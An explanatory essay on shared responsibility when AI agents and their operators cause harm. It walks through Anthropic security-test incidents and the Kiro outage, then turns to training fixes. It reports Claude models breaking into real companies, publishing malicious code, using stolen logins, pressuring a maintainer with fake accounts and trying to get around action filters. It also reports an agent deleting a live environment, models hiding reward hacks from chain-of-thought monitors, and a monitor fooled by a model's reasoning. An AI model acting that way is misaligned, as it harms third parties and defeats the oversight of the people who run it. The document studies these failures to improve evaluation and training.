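Developers can check an operator's takeover by simulating what the car would have done without it. In 2020, Matthew Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reported on 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators, plus a smaller distance without operators. Of the 47 collisions and other contacts they counted, 29 happened only in simulation, after an operator had taken over in the real car. The same check can identify a needless takeover if the simulator correctly predicts what other road users would have done. It is less useful when an operator should have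 taken over and didn't, because no takeover marks the moment for engineers to examine.

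## Incidents in which AI agents and staff both erred

AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, can also cause harm jointly with the people who run them. Two cases have detailed public accounts: a series of break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, and an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. In Dana's crash, she and the carmaker are separate parties, but Anthropic both built the agent and ran the tests, and Amazon both built the agent and employed the engineer who used it. Choosing between "human error" and "AI error" therefore does little to settle which company should answer for the harm, and matters more for deciding what to change.

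### Break-ins during security tests

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it measures how well the model can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a secret piece of text. A partner company, Irregular, built the exercises in this case. The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could search. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access, and neither company noticed.

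Anthropic found three incidents in July 2026 by checking 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic found a fourth in August, among records the first search had missed.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
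| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code in a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one security company's login details to enter its database | The session timed out while the model was preparing more malicious code |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule, searched for it online and broke into a real company's system | The model identified the company as real and stopped |
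| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, tried to abandon the task, then entered an outsider's machine | The model used up its computing allowance |

### From operational failure to misaligned behaviour

The first account, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic said the prompts had ruled out internet access, so the models took real systems for parts of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". Lifelike details in such a test are weak evidence that a system is real, because designers include them on purpose. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos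 5 had gone. It was somewhat optimistic about the newest model, the only one that had stopped on its own.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both an operational failure and two alignment issues. The full assessment, which Anthropic published on 9 September, defines those two behaviours:

- **Biased reasoning:** the model reads evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
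- **Recklessness:** the model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

The facts about the misconfiguration were the same as in July, but Anthropic relied less on the models' written reasoning, in which they had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. The September assessment concedes that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

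To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence that the systems were real, the investigators showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified about 1% as real. Unlike the copies, the model in the incident had been given a prompt stating that it had no internet access. A reader who trusts that prompt should interpret the same evidence differently, so some of the gap is due to the people who wrote the prompt.

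Other results are harder to attribute to the prompt. The investigators paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it had committed to publishing the malicious code, but in only about 15% by its 250th action, even though the prompt had not changed and signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. When the investigators described the question as a private note that no operator would read, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers, up from 13%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also gave some signs of doubts that it had not written down, though Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

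The most informative tests edited the record and re-ran the model from that point:

| Model | What the investigators added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | The model wrote far more often that they might be real, but acted outside the test about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never published the code by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
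| Mythos 5 | A reminder that only the named systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It still acted against the company in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs it only read data |
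| Internal model | A working command for abandoning a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |

Mythos 5 changed what it wrote in response to the evidence long before it changed its actions. Opus 4.7 erred differently, by assuming that somebody had authorised the attack while stating plainly in its reasoning that the company was real. When the investigators pressed the model to say who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

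The re-runs also undermined the encouraging sign from July. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, the internal model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. However, all these tests begin partway through a run, and a record already full of harmful actions may make further ones more likely.

### What Anthropic decided to fix

Anthropic paused its outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules:

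- Tests run in an isolated environment, by default without internet access, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- Testers check that the exercise is solvable, because an agent with an unreachable target often looks for another way to complete the task.
- Prompts list what is in scope and give instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
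- A monitor follows the run as it happens, ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope, and alerts a person.

This small change of wording is useful because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network again, whereas the description would become false and mislead the agent.

Adding monitors does not guarantee independent protection, because the fault that leads an agent to cause harm can also disable a monitor meant to catch it. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a language model that reviews records afterwards, on the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

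Anthropic is repairing flawed training tasks and adding tasks that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It had early versions of the latter tasks when it trained Mythos 5. Staff trained one version of the model with them and one without, and chose the one without, which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, and so to the agent's failure.

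### The Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to customers and urges its own engineers to use. On 19 February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an Amazon Web Services system in December 2025. The agent reportedly determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, adds that the outage mainly affected China and that the account came from four people familiar with the matter.

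The next day, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the problem had briefly interrupted one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of Amazon's 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

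Two controls should have protected the live system. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, and an engineer's account should limit what any tool running under it can do. Engadget quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". This explains how Kiro could have made such a change, but not why the authorisation step failed to prevent it. The repair needed would depend on the reason. The engineer may have approved the request without reading it, which would be overreliance much like that of the BlueCruise drivers. Alternatively, someone may have switched the requests off, or Kiro may have described the step misleadingly.

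The only specific new safeguard Amazon names in its statement is mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Kyler Middleton, an outside engineer at Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". But peer review helps only if the reviewer actually checks the work. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% said they did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

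According to Engadget, Amazon's leadership had also set a target of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If they were foreseeable, some of the responsibility lies with the managers who promoted the tool before tightening access, just as some lay with Uber's managers for leaving one operator alone in each car.

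### Would a correct setup have been enough?

Both setup errors almost certainly pass the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have happened without them. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If Kiro did delete the environment, it could not have done so from an account without permission to delete it.

That leaves open whether a more careful agent would have stopped on the evidence it had. Better permissions would have prevented the incident, but the agent's choice may also have been a but-for cause. Amazon argues that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with manual action. This shows that the permissions were dangerous, but if an engineer had needlessly deleted a live environment by hand, few people would say that the access controls were the only mistake.

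The evidence suggests that a more careful agent would have stopped in the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic gave nine models the record up to the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious code, and ran each for one turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, held back every time. They all had the same false prompt and the same evidence, so the difference came from the models. Newer models are not reliably careful, though, since Opus 5 almost never held back at a decision point in the internal model's record.

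A careful agent would have stopped even if it wasn't sure that the internet was real. In one follow-up exchange, the investigators asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. That is far too high a risk of attacking strangers' computers when the only benefit is solving an exercise. When the investigators asked why it was proceeding anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

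In separate security tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access (AISI, 2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted, and open internet access is no longer standard in its tests. Clearing up the misunderstanding with Irregular would not have corrected this behaviour.

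The test setup bears more of the responsibility for what the early version of Opus 4.6 did. After cutting off its target, the model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. The model was still careless to enter an outsider's machine, but it was right to try to quit first, and the people running the test had left it no working way to stop.

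The public evidence is not enough to answer the question for Kiro, because the answer depends on what the engineer asked for and what information Kiro had about the environment. It would be reasonable to delete something labelled as a disposable test copy, but not something labelled as live.

Why a model took a harmful action affects which fix will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. A simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was merely confused, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way around the filter. Mythos 5 falls between these cases. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the incidents, but when it re-ran the model behind a similar filter, the model often tried similar actions to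 get past a block. Its workarounds were simple, and the filter generally blocked those too.

### Companies as their own investigators

Amazon and Anthropic both initially cleared their products. Amazon blamed the nearest human, who remained anonymous, as Elish would predict, while Anthropic blamed its own operations. In its July report, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with blameless postmortems, which are meant to find repairs instead of culprits. This approach encourages staff to report mistakes, but accepting responsibility for the setup also made the model look better than it was. Anthropic's later assessment deserves more trust than its first, partly because it goes against the company's commercial interest and is based on experiments.

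Outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's account. Hakan (2026) reports in *The recent Anthropic security incident* that a member of an online group tracking AI agents had correctly identified the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. This confirms that the package existed but does not establish why the model published it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons more directly by recreating the British incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid grounds for treating its human targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree. AISI was partly judging its own conduct, because it had allowed the internet access, but it had no model to sell. Its findings support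 Anthropic's September diagnosis, though they concern a different incident.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree over why newer models behaved better in these tests. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the models could tell they were being tested. If they could tell, good results in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

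In September, Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for eight weeks, with an option to extend. No findings appear to be public as of early December 2026.

METR has published other reviews of Anthropic's work on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic later announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

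An investigator who sees only selected records cannot rule out other explanations. METR investigated the OpenAI break-in unpaid over six days on site and published its findings in August 2026, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, objects that on its first two visits METR relied on 285 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, that it received the full set only on the third, and that it never got the main model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. This access would bring them closer to the NTSB's position, although the NTSB can open an investigation without a carmaker's invitation.

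Amazon reviews its incidents internally, and no outside review of the Kiro outage appears to be public. Amazon's statement conflicts with the accounts of anonymous employees. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes this as a general problem, because incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Anthropic did publish the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of it.

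Even a complete transcript cannot show how often an agent would behave the same way. Dividing Anthropic's seven harmful runs by the 141,006 in its first search would not give a failure rate, because that search covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and nobody has published how many did. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But those runs used a program to try to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison between models is more informative than any of the percentages alone.

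## Correcting language models after a shared failure

After investigators establish what an AI agent and its user each did wrong, the developer still has to decide what to teach the next model. If the developer ignores the user's mistake, it may penalise the model for harm the model could not have prevented, but if it gives that mistake too much weight, it may teach the model nothing.

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI agent does 1,000 jobs deleting databases that engineers no longer need. In 100 of them, the engineer makes a mistake, such as naming a live database instead of an old copy, and the company loses data. In 40 of those, the loss would have happened whatever the agent did, because the engineer had also scheduled the whole disk for wiping that night. In the other 60, the agent could have prevented the loss by asking a question before deleting anything.

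### A penalty for every loss, or for none

The simplest correction is to penalise the agent for all 100 losses. If developers can replay each job many times from the same starting point, the 40 unavoidable losses do little damage to the training, because every attempt at those jobs gets the same penalty. But developers may have only one record of each incident. There is then no other attempt to compare it with, so the penalty makes the agent less likely to repeat whatever it did, even if it had sensibly asked the engineer to confirm the name.

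A penalty on all 100 losses can also teach the agent to refuse work. Suppose it earns 1 point for each job that goes well and loses 30 for each loss of data. An agent that always asks in time prevents the 60 avoidable losses but still scores 960 − 40 × 30 = −240 points. An agent that declines every job scores 0, provided the developer counts only losses in jobs the agent accepted. Refusing therefore scores better than careful work, even though the other 40 losses still happen. Too large a collision penalty similarly teaches a driving program to stay parked, although staying parked does prevent the collision.

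Penalising only the 60 avoidable losses, as a difference reward would, removes this problem. The careful agent then earns 960 points.

Excusing the model whenever a person made a mistake removes all 100 penalties, including the 60 useful ones. Questions take time, so the agent would learn not to ask them, even when an engineer hasn't named the right database and its care matters most. The excuse could also reward the agent for drawing people into its errors. If a hasty approval counts as a human mistake, the agent could avoid a penalty by getting a busy engineer to click "approve".

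### What the model could have known

A loss can be avoidable in hindsight even though the agent had no particular reason to ask. A developer could instead judge the act, and penalise the agent whenever it deletes a database despite a warning sign, such as a log showing that someone used it an hour ago. Here is how the 1,000 jobs might divide, leaving out the 760 that had neither a warning sign nor a loss:

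| What happened | Jobs | Penalise every loss | Penalise avoidable losses | Judge the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss, no warning sign | 30 | Penalty | None | None |
| Unavoidable loss, agent ignored a sign | 10 | Penalty | None | Penalty |
| Avoidable loss, no warning sign | 25 | Penalty | Penalty | None |
| Avoidable loss, agent ignored a sign | 35 | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| No loss, agent ignored a sign | 140 | None | None | Penalty |

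A developer who judges the agent by its acts penalizes it 185 times, including 140 times for jobs in which the company lost nothing, perhaps because it had a backup. The agent was as careless in those jobs as in the ones that went badly, so a developer who penalizes it only after harm ignores most of the evidence of its carelessness.

A judge who grades the agent's acts can be wrong about what counts as careful. Of the 815 jobs with no warning sign, 25 ended in an avoidable loss. Each loss counts for 30 points, so the average loss is about 0.92 points per job. If asking a question loses the agent fewer points than that, it should ask on every job, even when there is no warning sign. Training on avoidable losses would teach the agent to do this, but training on the verdicts of a judge who thinks silence is reasonable in such cases would not. It is probably best to judge acts, but to use the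 record of outcomes to estimate how much risk each act carried.

The judge also has to choose whether to assess the model by what it believed or by what it should have believed, a choice that Chockler and Halpern left open in their definition of blame. The second standard is easier to apply to a model because a complete transcript contains everything the model received. A developer can ask what a careful agent would have done with the same inputs, whereas a crash investigator has no comparable record of what a driver saw.

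The right repair still depends partly on what the model noticed, because misunderstanding the user's wishes and knowingly violating them call for different training. *Why Do Models Task Game* tries to separate the two for models that seek credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. It finds that whether one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, behaves this way depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earns points. A simple misunderstanding of the user's wishes should not depend on who is checking.

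### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, is the most convenient evidence of what it noticed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

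The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its hacks.

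The 61% measures only how often certain language appeared. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of 28%, so it still mentioned most of them at the end.

From one small run, I conclude only that penalising visible signs of a fault can make them rarer without making the fault itself rarer.

 Penalties that depend only on a model's actions may not have this effect.

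This result suggests a danger in correcting models after shared failures. Suppose a judge penalises the database agent more heavily when its reasoning mentions a doubt about the name and it deletes the database anyway. The agent can avoid the extra penalty either by asking the engineer or by deleting the database without writing down the doubt. If it learns to leave out the doubt, investigators lose evidence they need to separate the agent's failure from the engineer's. It is safer to base the penalty on the agent's inputs and actions and use its reasoning only for diagnosis.

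Keeping a model's chain of thought separate from its reward function is hard. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. Misleading reasoning can also have other causes. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original version. The models then learned to hack while their reasoning described solving the problem properly.

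Even without such accidents, a model's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from indirect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

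One remedy is to train directly for informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning helps predict its own output, without judging whether the reasoning looks good or bad. They tried this on three models after earlier training had made their reasoning less informative, and all three became easier to monitor.

### Effects that run through people

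An agent's behaviour also changes how carefully people check it. Suppose that 2% of the changes an agent makes to a company's software contain a serious fault, and that a fault does harm unless an engineer checks the change properly. The agent can present its work in three ways (these figures are invented too):

| How the agent presents a change | Changes that engineers check | Changes that cause harm |
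|---|---|---|
| Confidently | 50% | 1.0% |
| With an accurate note of its doubts | 80% | 0.4% |
| With an exaggerated warning | 95% | 0.1% |

If the agent's reward depends on the actual harm, the exaggerated warning scores best, which gives the agent an incentive to frighten people. If the developer instead calculates the reward as though engineers always checked half the changes, every style scores the same. The agent then has no incentive to mention its doubts, and it has an incentive to hide them if users rate confident answers slightly higher. Engineers would come to rely on the agent too much, and the reward would not reflect the resulting harm.

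Measuring agent-specific effects would show how much of the harm occurs through the engineers' responses, but it wouldn't settle whether to include that part in the reward. Accurate warnings are meant to influence people, but a reward based on harm treats informing people and alarming them alike, because both reduce harm by changing how people respond. Penalizing the agent for wasting engineers' time would discourage exaggeration in this case, though other ways of steering people, such as flattery, may not waste anyone's time.

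### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive to steer. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. An agent has an incentive to control something when a chain of causes leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Their method cuts the chain during training:

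1. The designer decides which part of the world, Z, is delicate, and chooses a default action.
2. A simulation estimates how Z would have developed after the default action.
3. The designer calculates the reward for the agent's real action as if Z had developed in that way.
4. Training favours actions that score well on this calculation.

In symbols, where U is the total reward, a is the agent's action and ā is the default, the agent maximises

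$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

instead of U(a, Z_a), the reward it would really get.

In a toy experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If a random action makes it push the person in anyway, it then takes the short path, which is now clear.

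The second experiment simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. An ordinary system gradually made users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm it without trying to influence it. Human attention is not stable in this sense, because people come to rely too much on reliable automation whether or not its training rewarded that effect. If a designer treated the engineers' attention as delicate, the system would get no reward for drawing it with an exaggerated warning, but also none for drawing it with an accurate one. Using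 a path-specific objective therefore amounts to ignoring overreliance. The problem is worse for language models than for most systems, because nearly everything useful that a chatbot does works by changing what somebody believes.

The method also has practical difficulties. The designer has to pick a sensible default action. When effects unfold over several steps, the designer usually cannot work out what Z would have been from experiments alone, and so needs a simulator that models people well.

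A later paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its reward. Cutting this path, as the method does, therefore removes the agent's intention to influence people, but the agent can still influence them as a side effect.

The developer could partly solve this problem by rewarding warnings separately, scoring each stated doubt by how well it matched the agent's real error rate, whether or not the engineer responded. Accurate warnings would then score higher than exaggerated ones. The developer would still have to measure overreliance across many users and reduce it by other means, such as the design of the approval screen. This suggestion follows from the argument, but neither paper tested the combination.

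### Training on cases or on reasons

Developers can also correct a model with examples of good behaviour. Anthropic's experience suggests that explaining why a behaviour is right works better than giving the model close copies of the incident in which the agent does the right thing instead.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples. The sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

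| Training examples | Size | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers wanted examples with better reasoning, so they gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through with them. These examples look much less like the test, yet training on them worked as well as training on a set 28 times as large. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit, where the copies trained on test-like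 dilemmas improved less.

The improvement depended on how the advice was written. Late in producing those examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misaligned choices rose to 19%. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a possible case of the same effect in reverse, in which a model learned to cheat even though the labels on its training examples were correct. The model stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% of the reasoning analysed, so the examples may have taught a motive along with the right answers.

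An example that closely copies the database incident would show the agent refusing to delete a live database with a misleading name. In an advice example, an engineer might ask what to do about an instruction to shut down a server that still seems to be in use, and the answer would explain why checking is worth the delay. If the results carry over, advice examples should help with a wider range of human mistakes. This is an inference, because none of the three tests that Kutasov and colleagues used includes an honest human error that contributes to the harm. They also warn that their methods do not replace well-designed rewards and would not stop a model from learning to hack in training tasks that encourage it.

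Lindsey, who leads the same company's interpretability work, is less optimistic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

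Some corrections carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents could use existing public benchmarks for each failure, but a developer correcting a shared failure would first have to build one that includes realistic human mistakes.

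The stage of training at which a developer intervenes also matters. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to its initial training on text and later training on example answers, and little of it to reinforcement learning. The paper cautions against assuming that this holds for other models, but if it did, good examples might correct them more effectively than carefully calculated penalties. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This method might show whether penalising an agent for its part in a shared failure was teaching it to check, to refuse or to keep its doubts to itself.
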